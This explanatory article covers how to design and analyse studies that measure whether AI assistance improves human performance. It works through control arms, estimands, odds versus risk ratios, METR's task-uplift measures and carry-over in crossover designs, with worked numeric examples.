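# Measuring whether AI assistance improves human performance: paired uplift studies, fair comparisons and replay verification

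## What is an uplift study, and what does its software do?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI tool changes people's performance. This change is called uplift, and it can be zero or negative. Researchers give people the same kind of work with and without the tool and compare the results. Most uplift studies are randomized controlled trials, the design medical researchers use to test drugs, and the tool is usually a chatbot or coding assistant built on a large language model.

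Suppose an accounting firm wants to know whether an AI assistant helps its bookkeepers find mistakes in spreadsheets. It has eight bookkeepers and four spreadsheets, each with ten planted mistakes. All eight bookkeepers get the same spreadsheets, manuals and two-hour time limit, but only four get the assistant. The bookkeepers with the assistant find 29 of the 40 mistakes on average, and the others find 23.

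Each condition in such a comparison is called an arm. The bookkeepers with the assistant are the treatment arm, and those without it are the control arm. Maria, who had the assistant, found 31 mistakes in two hours. The firm wants to know how many she would have found in the same two hours without the assistant. This missing result is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe it, because Maria spent those two hours with the assistant, so the firm uses the control arm's results in its place.

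The more alike the two groups are, the better the stand-in. If the firm had let people choose, the most able bookkeepers might have picked the assistant, and their skill, rather than the assistant, might explain the six extra mistakes found. Random assignment removes that choice by using a coin or a random number generator to decide who goes into which arm, but the groups can still differ. With eight people, one arm will get at least three of the four best bookkeepers about half the time. To address this, the firm can recruit more people or use a paired design, in which everyone checks two spreadsheets with the assistant and two without, and the firm compares each person's results with and without it.

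### Why the model's own score is not enough

The firm could run a simpler test by giving the four spreadsheets to the assistant alone and counting the mistakes it catches. AI developers routinely do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. But if the assistant caught 36 of 40 mistakes on its own, the firm still wouldn't know whether the bookkeepers give it the right sheet, believe its correct warnings and reject its false ones.

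The gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with its help can be very large. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a medical problem and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Three arms each used a different language model. The control arm used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. When the researchers gave the full descriptions straight to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control arm did better than the people using models, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The study detected no difference between the arms in how well people chose what to do next, from staying at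 home to calling an ambulance.

The transcripts suggest why the models' knowledge often did not reach users' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Users also often left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their results correlated only weakly with real people's results.

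The models in that trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and a newer one may be much better at asking for a missing symptom, so the percentages should not be applied to current systems. The distinction between the two quantities still matters, because the only sure way to learn how well people do with a tool is to watch them use it.

In most experiments, people perform better with AI assistance. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers and found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations on average. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI averaged 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the human alone and the AI alone. The gains from assistance were larger where the AI alone beat the human alone, so the AI's solo performance was still informative. These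 averages are a rough guide, because results varied a great deal between experiments and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human checks.

For this reason Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend a third condition, in which the AI works alone. At the firm, this condition would show that bookkeepers with the assistant catch more mistakes (29) than bookkeepers without it (23), but still miss seven that the assistant catches alone. It would also help to detect when people simply hand in the model's output.

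Uplift also does not mean that people have learned anything. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants performed better while they had AI help but showed no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Those who did best with help tended to do worse alone. They still rated their success in the unassisted work higher than people who had never had the help rated theirs.

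### What people mean by "uplift"

In AI safety, "uplift" usually means added capability to do harm. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), a government body that tests advanced models, described "human uplift evaluations" as assessments of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. The safety paper by Vaccaro and colleagues similarly defines "harmful capability uplift" as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

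These definitions depend mainly on the comparison with existing tools, because a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little. The comparison is also easy to leave out. In the same document, the AI Safety Institute reported an early project on whether language models make cyber-attacks easier for novices. Security experts judged how well the models did on each stage of an attack, but nobody measured people working without a model. A project like that can support a guess about uplift, but it cannot measure uplift because it has no control arm.

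Researchers who study productivity are interested in any gain. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) is a randomized productivity experiment in which access to an assistant raised task performance among both more and less educated participants and closed 75% of the gap between them. A trial about dangerous capabilities can have the same design. The two differ mostly in whose result matters, since an employer cares about the typical worker and a security agency cares about the most determined attacker.

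Even the organisations that run or commission these studies use "uplift" differently. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that the research organisation RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from AI access, while Anthropic ties it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI, when it used the word at all, meant improvement from one model version to the next, with no humans involved. Kelly and colleagues prefer "AI evaluation RCT" (for randomized controlled trial), because "uplift" implies an improvement and a trial may show none, or show harm. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term "a misnomer" for the same reason, but keep it because policy circles have settled on it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown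 University, the term also appears in the EU's code of practice for AI providers, which lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful output from a model) as examples of expected evaluations.

### The parts of a harness

A harness is the software and procedures that assign the conditions, deliver the tasks, record the sessions, grade the work and compute the result. It is a combination of parts rather than a standard product, and the parts come from separate traditions, including medical trials, online behavioural experiments and the testing of AI agents. Kelly and colleagues give reasons for most of these parts in their 33 guidelines, but nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the guidelines are better.

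The bookkeepers' spreadsheets come from a task bank, which holds the tasks with their instructions, time limits and answer keys. Fixing the tasks in advance prevents one arm from getting easier work than the other. Good answer keys take effort to write. For the medical trial, three doctors revised ten scenarios until they all agreed on the right course of action, and four other doctors then listed the relevant conditions. The firm should also try the spreadsheets on a few outsiders before the study, because if everyone finds all 40 mistakes, the study can't show a difference between the arms.

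An assignment program then randomly assigns participants to the arms, so that nobody, including the researchers, can steer the strongest people into the arm they favour. The program starts from a seed, a number from which a random number generator always produces the same sequence. The firm stores the seed so that an outsider can repeat the assignment. For studies with fewer than 500 people, Kelly and colleagues advise first grouping participants by expertise and experience with AI, then assigning them at random within each group.

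Maria now sits down in one of two working environments. They should be the same apart from the assistant, or the firm may credit the assistant with a gain that came from a better layout. One way to keep them the same is to give the control arm an identical screen with the AI features switched off. The treatment environment also needs a pinned version, meaning an identified model and configuration that stay fixed for the whole study.

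While Maria works, a clock and logger record when she opens each spreadsheet, what she asks the assistant, what it replies and what she hands in. The log, her assignment and her grades make up the run record. Without the log, the firm would have to rely on people's own accounts of how long they worked and whether they used the assistant. Every file carries Maria's participant number so that her score isn't recorded in someone else's row.

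The grader can be a person or a program, and applies the same scoring rules to all the work. Human graders see the submissions in random order, with no sign of which arm each came from, so their opinions of AI don't affect the marks.

An analysis script calculates the reported difference from the grades. The firm should name the one outcome that counts, here the number of mistakes found, before collecting any data. If it waited, it could test speed, accuracy and job satisfaction and report whichever looked best.

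Finally, the replay check re-executes recorded steps and compares the output with the recorded results. It catches published numbers that the stored sessions do not produce. This check is the least established part of the harness because its methods come from work on AI agents (models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools), and extending them to studies of people is an inference.

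Some of these parts already exist as finished software. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) presents a platform on which a researcher describes an entire experiment in a single configuration file, including the pages, timers, random assignment and the AI model's instructions. The platform checks the file, runs the live sessions and exports timestamped messages and document edits. It has run an experiment in which 2,234 online participants produced advertising campaigns, some paired with another person and some with an AI. Ju and Aral, who co-founded the company that maintains Pairit, describe the resulting designs as directly reproducible. This is true of the protocol, which another laboratory can run again with new people and new replies from the model, but rerunning it does not replay the original sessions.

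Ready-made platforms are still rare. Qian (2025) notes in *Deliberate Lab* that most live experiments with several participants need custom engineering, which makes them hard to repeat. The paper presents an open-source alternative from Google DeepMind, also called Deliberate Lab. In the platform's first 12 months of public use, 88 experimenters ran studies on it with 9,195 participants.

### Who runs these studies

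Much of what outsiders know about how uplift studies are run comes from interviews. In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues, a RAND-led team, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running an uplift study with a language model. They began with researchers who had published studies and AI developers whose model reports mentioned such work, then asked each interviewee to suggest others, approaching 53 people in all. They left out studies that compare people against an AI working alone, because nobody in those uses the AI, and studies in which participants only read prepared AI output.

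The interviews covered 16 studies. Six dealt with biology or biological risk, and the rest with software engineering, cybersecurity, medicine and other fields. Seven of the 16 concerned worst-case misuse in some way. Nine were public, four were under review, and the other three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations to others, so the interviews provide little evidence about the trials that developers run on their own models before release.

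Fifteen of the 16 studies were randomized trials with at least two arms. They ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A study that splits 110 people evenly between two arms has about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance threshold. Half a standard deviation is roughly the average gain in *AutoAnalysis*, and a study of this size would usually miss much smaller effects.

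## What number does an uplift study report?

The bookkeepers with the assistant found 29 of the 40 planted mistakes on average, and those without it found 23. The firm could correctly report either that people with the assistant found 26% more mistakes or that they missed 35% fewer. Before choosing, it has to decide exactly what quantity it wants to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand. ICH, the body that harmonises the rules for testing medicines across countries, describes an estimand in its training material for drug trials as a summary of what the outcomes would be in the same patients under each treatment.

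Without a clear estimand, researchers can produce a precise number that nobody can use. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) compare such results to the answer "42" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where the question was too vague for the answer to help. They want researchers to specify who the effect applies to, which actions they compare, what outcome they measure and when, and how they contrast the results. For the firm, the estimand might be the average difference in how many planted mistakes its own bookkeepers find in two hours when they have the manuals and this version of the assistant, compared with the manuals alone.

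The firm also has to decide how to count people who ignore the tool. Suppose one of the four bookkeepers with access never opens the assistant. If the firm keeps her in the treatment arm, it estimates the effect of giving people access, which is what it needs to know before it buys licences. Researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis. The per-protocol effect is a different estimand, the effect if everyone used the assistant as planned. The firm can't find it by just dropping her from the data, because people who skip the assistant may already be better or worse at the job.

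### Differences, ratios and odds

When each attempt either succeeds or fails, researchers mostly use three measures. Write p₁ for the success rate with AI and p₀ for the rate without it:

- difference in success rates = p₁ − p₀
- risk ratio = p₁ / p₀
- odds ratio = (p₁ / (1 − p₁)) / (p₀ / (1 − p₀))

The bookkeepers found 72.5% of the mistakes with the assistant and 57.5% without it, a difference of 15 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.26. The odds of finding a mistake are the number found divided by the number missed. They were 29 to 11, or 2.64, with the assistant and 23 to 17, or 1.35, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.95.

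Few people think in odds, but odds ratios are common because logistic regression produces them, and researchers often use that method to adjust yes-or-no outcomes for differences between participants. Odds ratios are also symmetrical. If the firm counts missed mistakes instead of found ones, the odds ratio becomes its reciprocal, changing from 1.95 to 0.51. Risk ratios lack this symmetry, so the same result can be described as 26% more mistakes found or 35% fewer missed.

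Readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues (2011) write in *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* that the two are close when the outcome is rare, below about 10%, but can differ greatly when it is common. In one trial they cite, 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one kind of drug label and 3 of 14 made one with another. The odds ratio was 13.4, but the risk ratio was 3.7, meaning that an error was 3.7 times as likely with the first label. Knol and colleagues also checked 193 trials with yes-or-no main outcomes from leading medical journals. Of the 24 that reported an odds ratio for that outcome, none warned readers about the difference.

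### How much did AI help biology novices?

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with little or no laboratory experience solve hard biology problems on a computer. The eight sets of tasks were all relevant to biosecurity and had time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. In the treatment condition, participants could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. In the control condition, they could search the internet but not use any language model.

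Ten participants, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47 participants, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding tasks. They usually did one task each, in one condition only.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than novices without them, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Its 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) is 2.63 to 6.87. The adjusted accuracies were about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so novices with models were right about 3.4 times as often. If accuracy without models is 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 12% to 27% with them.

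The measures differ more on one of the eight sets, the Virology Capabilities Test. Novices averaged 0.277 on it with models and 0.051 without them. Treating these averages as success rates gives a difference of 22.6 points and a risk ratio of about 5.4. The odds are 0.277 / 0.723 = 0.383 with models and 0.051 / 0.949 = 0.054 without them, so the odds ratio is about 7.1. "Times more accurate" could refer to either ratio. Taken literally, it could also mean 4.4, because something 5.4 times as large is 4.4 times larger. The share of wrong answers fell by only 24%, from 94.9% to 72.3%.

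The choice of measure can also change which test shows the larger effect. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 0.413 with models and 0.104 without them. Zhang and colleagues describe this gap as larger than the one on the virology test. It is larger in points, but both ratios are smaller. The table adds the bookkeepers and a made-up drug trial from Knol and colleagues, two cases with the same difference in points but different odds ratios.

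| Comparison | Treatment | Control | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 72.5% | 57.5% | 15.0 points | 1.26 | 1.95 |
| Drug trial | 85.0% | 70.0% | 15.0 points | 1.21 | 2.43 |
| Virology test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.6 points | 5.43 | 7.13 |
| Pathogen test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 30.9 points | 3.97 | 6.06 |

Knol and colleagues recommend reporting risk ratios rather than odds ratios. If researchers also report both success rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they want.

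Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour task, where they scored 0.534 compared with 0.582 for novices without models, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave everyone the key research paper, so participants had to interpret a source rather than find one. They had also accidentally left part of one question out of the instructions, and could not use three of its ten marking criteria. Only about 15 people did this task, too few to show that models make no difference to such work.

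The overall figure may not describe a typical novice, because ten people produced all the results on six of the eight sets and some participants had experience testing language models. Even so, models working alone often beat the novices using them.

### Changes in time

Studies of speed usually report how much longer or shorter the work takes. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial with software developers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They define the change as

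S = E[time with AI] / E[time without AI] − 1

E is the expected, or average, value. A negative S means tasks take less time with AI. In their trial, S was +19%, so tasks took longer with AI.

A percentage change in time corresponds to a different percentage change in speed. If S is −50%, each task takes half as long, so people finish twice as many per hour, a 100% gain in speed. If S is +19%, they finish about 16% fewer per hour.

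Because S compares average times, long tasks count for more than short ones. Suppose AI cuts a 10-minute task to 5 minutes and lengthens a 100-minute task to 110. The total rises from 110 minutes to 115, so S is +4.5%. Averaging the two percentage changes, −50% and +10%, would instead give −20%, an apparent time saving.

Becker and colleagues estimated S with a regression on the logarithm of each task's time, adjusting for how long the developers had expected the task to take. This method matches the ratio of average times only if the unexplained variation in times is the same with and without AI. That variation differs in the two-task example, where using logarithms would give −26%. In their own study, Becker and colleagues also calculated the simple ratio of averages and got a similar result to the regression.

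### When AI changes which tasks people do

All these measures compare people who do the same tasks. In ordinary work, people who get an AI tool often start to spend their time differently. In May 2026, METR therefore distinguished between old tasks, which people would do on a typical day before they have AI, and new tasks, which they choose once they have it. This leads to three measures:

- uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI / time they take with it
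- uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks would take without AI / time they take with it
- uplift in value = value of the work people choose with AI / value of the work they choose without it

In METR's example, a software engineer spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). Each takes an hour, and she does four of each. An AI tool then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

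Her old tasks took 8 hours and would take 4 + 2 = 6 with AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 / 6, or +33%. Her new tasks take 8 hours and would have taken 4 + 8 = 12 without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 / 8, or +50%. METR supposes that the value of her day's work is the square root of documents × pull requests, which rewards a balance between them. That value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, so the uplift in value is +41%.

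The three figures are further apart when AI speeds up one task much more than another. Suppose a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes one hour either way. Under the same formula for value, the engineer still does best by splitting her day equally between the two tasks. Without AI she produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and with AI she produces four of each.

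- Old tasks: 8 / (4 + 0.8) = 1.67, or +67%
- Value: √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) = 2.24, or +124%
- New tasks: (4 + 20) / 8 = 3, or +200%

In both cases the uplift in value lies between the other two. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) shows that it always does if people divide a fixed amount of time so as to produce the most value, and if doing twice as much of everything produces exactly twice the value. The first condition requires people to know how much AI helps with each task.

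The engineer's first example shows why. With AI, she could finish her old tasks in six hours and use the other two to do a third more of everything, which would make her day worth 33% more. If she prefers a different mix, that mix must be worth at least as much, so the uplift in value can't be below 33%. Without AI, her new tasks would need 12 hours, so in eight hours she could do two thirds of each, worth two thirds of her day with AI. She chose her old tasks instead, so they must have been worth at least that much, and the uplift in value can't be above 50%. Economists have long used the same reasoning to measure the cost of living when prices change and shoppers switch products.

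Real people can break these assumptions. They choose tasks according to how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong, as the developers in METR's trial were when they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Suppose the engineer mistakenly thinks the tool speeds up documents, so she spends six hours on documents and two on pull requests. She produces six documents and four pull requests. The uplift on new tasks is (6 + 4) / 8, or +25%, which is below the +33% for old tasks. The uplift in value is √(6 × 4) / 4, or +22%, which is below both. The order can also fail if people spend time learning a tool for later benefit, or if doubling everything they produce less than doubles its value.

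Even when the order holds, the uplift on new tasks can exceed the uplift in value by any amount. METR uses "Cadillac tasks" to mean low-value work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Either Cunningham or Whitfill, for example, began building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app might have taken him months without AI, so the time saving looks enormous. But he had built almost none before, which suggests they were not worth much to him.

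METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long seven staff members' AI-assisted coding would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because staff used AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a small sample, such work made up 3.5 of 8 code changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, is similarly cautious about its own estimates, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

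When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI increased their speed by a factor of 3 but the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Both self-reported estimates may be too high.

Counting output has a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that code and other work combine as in the engineer's square-root formula. Eight times the code then makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The estimate barely changes if other work can replace code more or less easily than the formula implies. It would be too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, much of the extra code is barely useful, or researchers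 write it because it's fun. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

### What a fixed set of tasks measures

Most uplift trials fix the tasks in advance, so they leave out whatever people gain by switching to other work. If researchers take a fair sample of the work people did before AI, they estimate the uplift on old tasks. In the engineer's first example, S would be 6 / 8 − 1 = −25%, equivalent to an uplift of +33%. If researchers instead sample the work people choose now that they have AI, they estimate the uplift on new tasks.

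The measured uplift also depends on the mix of tasks. A study that gave the engineer only pull requests would find that AI doubled her speed, while one that gave her only documents would find no gain. To estimate the uplift on old tasks, researchers need to include both kinds of work in the proportions she did before.

Some estimates combine old and new tasks. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the chatbot Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They weighted each kind of work by how common it was before AI, but took the time savings from conversations people had chosen to have with Claude. METR thinks this probably overstates the gain, because people tend to use a chatbot for the parts of their job where it saves the most time.

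METR's own developer trials are also hard to classify, because developers proposed the tasks and may have chosen a mixture of old and new ones. In a later trial, 30% to 50% of developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot.

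## Why compare people with themselves, and when does that mislead?

When the accounting firm gives the assistant to only four of its eight bookkeepers, it uses a parallel-group design. It could instead use one of two paired designs. In a crossover, everyone works both with and without the assistant, in random order, so Maria might have it in the morning and a colleague might have it in the afternoon. The firm could also randomize tasks within each person, flipping a coin for each of Maria's spreadsheets to decide whether she can use the assistant, much as METR randomized its developers' tasks.

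Maria's skill raises her scores in both conditions, so it cancels out when the firm subtracts one score from the other. The drawback of pairing is that her morning session can affect her afternoon scores.

### How many people does pairing save?

Write σ² for the variance of people's scores in one condition, and assume it is the same in both. The average score of n people has a variance of σ²/n. With n people in each of two parallel arms, the two averages are independent, so the variance of the difference between them is the sum:

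Variance with parallel groups = σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n

In a paired study, n people each supply two scores. Write ρ for the correlation between a person's score with AI and the same person's score without it. The variance of one person's difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ², and averaging over n people gives:

Variance with pairing = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

The parallel study also uses 2n people rather than n, so for equal precision it needs 2 / (1 − ρ) times as many people as the paired study. An exercise sheet from the University of Manchester (2015) gives an equivalent formula, 2 × (1 + variance between people / variance within a person). Pairing reduces the number of people needed most when people differ a lot from each other but each performs consistently.

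Suppose researchers expect AI to raise scores by 0.4 standard deviations. They want an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual two-sided 5% threshold. The true effect then has to be 2.80 times its standard error, which is 1.96 to reach the threshold plus 0.84 so that 80% of possible results fall beyond it. Setting the variance accordingly gives:

- Parallel groups: n = 2 × 2.80² / 0.4² = 98 per arm, or 196 people
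- Pairing with ρ = 0.6: n = 2 × (1 − 0.6) × 2.80² / 0.4² = 39.2, or about 40 people

Exact calculations add a few people to each figure. Pairing reduces the number of sessions by less than it reduces the number of people, because 40 people doing two sessions each makes 80 sessions, compared with 196 for parallel groups. Kelly and colleagues set a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which requires about 333 people in parallel groups or 67 in a paired design.

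Researchers have to guess ρ before they start, and 0.6 can be far too high. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for osteoarthritis in knee X-rays with and without an AI model. The average gain in accuracy was 0.60 times the typical spread in students' scores, but only 0.44 times the spread in their individual gains. If scores varied about equally in both conditions, these figures imply that ρ was about 0.07. None of the students had medical training, so they may have differed little in lasting skill, which is the variation that pairing removes. With ρ = 0.07, the study in the example would need about 91 people instead of 40.

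Many paired studies are much smaller than that. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 crossover experiments and found a median of 21 participants. Even with ρ = 0.6, a study with 21 participants has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.55 standard deviations or larger.

### Learning, fatigue and different tasks

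By the afternoon, Maria knows what kinds of mistakes to expect, but she is also tired, and her new spreadsheets may be harder. If all the bookkeepers had the assistant in the afternoon, the firm could not separate the assistant's effect from these changes.

*Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* had five physicians read 82 X-rays unaided, then again with AI after a four-week gap. The researchers fixed this order so that exposure to the AI could not influence the unaided readings. However, any improvement that came from having read the same X-rays before would be credited to the AI.

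Randomizing whether people use the assistant in their first or second session keeps the effect of practice from distorting the average result. Suppose that two spreadsheets contain 20 mistakes each, and that bookkeepers working alone find 12 in their first session. The assistant helps them find 3 more, and practice adds 1 in the second session. Bookkeepers who use the assistant second find 4 more mistakes with it than without it, while those who use it first find 2 more. If the two groups are the same size, the average difference is 3, which is the assistant's effect.

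| Order | First session | Second session | With assistant minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant first | 15 | 13 | +2 |
| Assistant second | 12 | 16 | +4 |

The average difference is +3, which is correct because practice makes the assistant look worse in one group and better in the other by the same amount. Fatigue cancels in the same way, as long as it affects both conditions equally.

Tasks can also differ in difficulty. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), participants inspected one document describing planned software in the first session and another in the second, using ChatGPT in only one of the sessions. If the second document was harder, it was harder for both groups, so its difficulty cancels out, as the effect of practice does. But the researchers cannot tell whether scores changed between sessions because of practice or because of the document.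 *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) varied the order of two programming tasks as well as the order of the conditions. It used four groups so that each task appeared both first and second, with and without AI.

### Why balancing the order doesn't remove carry-over

Carry-over is an effect of the first condition that persists into the second. Suppose the bookkeepers who start with the assistant come to rely on it, and then find 2 fewer mistakes when they work alone. Their second score in the table falls from 13 to 11, and their difference rises from +2 to +4. The average over both groups is now +4, although the assistant still adds only 3. If they had instead learned from the assistant to look for a certain type of mistake, and so found 2 more when working alone, their second score would be 15 and the average would fall to +2.

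The order is balanced in both cases, but using the assistant affects people's later work without it, while working alone doesn't affect their later work with it. Penn State's *15.2*, part of an online statistics course, explains that carry-over biases a two-session crossover only when it differs between the conditions. The error is half the difference between the two carry-over effects, so a carry-over of 2 mistakes shifted the average by 1.

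Ho and Min (2025) explain in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* why the second session can mislead. Randomization ensures that in the first session the groups differ only by chance and by their condition, as in a parallel-group trial. In the second session, they also differ in which condition they have already experienced. The usual estimate is a weighted average of the estimates from the two sessions, so it is unbiased only if the second session's estimate is also unbiased. Ho and Min give the example of a hypothetical opioid that relieves back pain but causes severe withdrawal. In their crossover trial, the patients who take it first are in such pain afterwards that the drug appears to make back pain worse.

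One check is to compare the assistant's apparent effects in the first and second sessions. Ho and Min recommend this as a first step but warn that the two estimates can differ by chance or agree because two biases cancel. Crossovers attract researchers because they allow small samples, but chance differences are large in small samples.

Some researchers test for carry-over and discard the second session if the test is significant. According to Penn State, this procedure produces too many false positives, partly because the carry-over test and the first-session comparison are highly correlated. Discarding the second session would also turn the 40 people in the earlier example into two parallel arms of 20, with only a 24% chance of detecting the effect.

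### Does using AI affect later work without it?

Whether this matters for uplift studies depends on how much using AI changes what people do next. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group solved problems with a sidebar containing GPT-5, which already had the solutions, and the other group worked without AI. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone, with the option to skip any of them.

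| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could solve 3 by copying its answers, so more of the weakest stayed in the AI arm. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control arm and only 6 of the 191 in the AI arm. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took without AI at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

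The harm also seems to depend on how people use AI. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. People chose how to use the assistant, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* found no such harm. Its 1,174 participants did a business task with or without an assistant, then answered questions about it without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse, and the less-educated among them scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than similar people who had not used it. This test was less demanding than Liu and colleagues' because the questions concerned the same business problem, so people could draw on what the assistant had already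 told them. These participants could also earn more by answering well, whereas in Liu and colleagues' first two experiments pay did not depend on correct answers and people lost nothing by giving up.

Researchers planning a crossover therefore can't assume there is no carry-over, or even predict its direction. If the 6-point drop from the second fractions experiment occurred in a two-session crossover, and nothing else carried over, the study would overstate uplift by 3 percentage points. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of work, so their results don't show whether the drop would last until the next day.

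### How long should people wait between conditions?

If carry-over fades, researchers can wait for it to go by leaving a gap between conditions, called a washout period. In drug trials this can be five times the drug's half-life, which leaves only about 3% of the drug in the blood. Researchers have no comparable figure for how long a habit lasts, and a skill may never fade. Penn State gives the example of educational tests, where what people learn in the first period may affect them permanently.

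Waiting between conditions is also uncommon in software engineering experiments. Only 3 of the 67 that Frattini and colleagues reviewed had a washout period. One lasted 30 minutes, another lasted a day, and the third had no stated length. *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* used a washout period of one week.

Baltay and colleagues' X-ray study left a longer gap of 28 days between sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 68 students to start with or without the AI. Everyone judged the same 50 X-rays in both sessions, so neither condition had harder images, but students might have remembered their earlier answers. The long gap made that less likely. It also gave students time to drop out, and 17 of the 68 missed the second session. Ten of those had started with the AI and seven without it. A crossover study loses a whole pair of results when one person leaves, and its result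 can be biased if the first condition influences who comes back.

Baltay and colleagues found no detectable carry-over (p = 0.554), but this is weak evidence that there was none. In a two-session crossover, a test for carry-over has to compare people who started with AI against those who started without it. These are separate groups, here of 24 and 27 people, so the comparison doesn't benefit from pairing.

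The study scored students' answers against two answer keys. With a radiologist panel as the key, the odds of a correct answer were 24% lower in the second session. Because the order was random, this barely affected the comparison. Adjusting for it changed the odds ratio for AI assistance from 1.16 to 1.19, and neither was statistically significant. With the public dataset's labels as the key, AI assistance raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, and there was no detectable difference between sessions.

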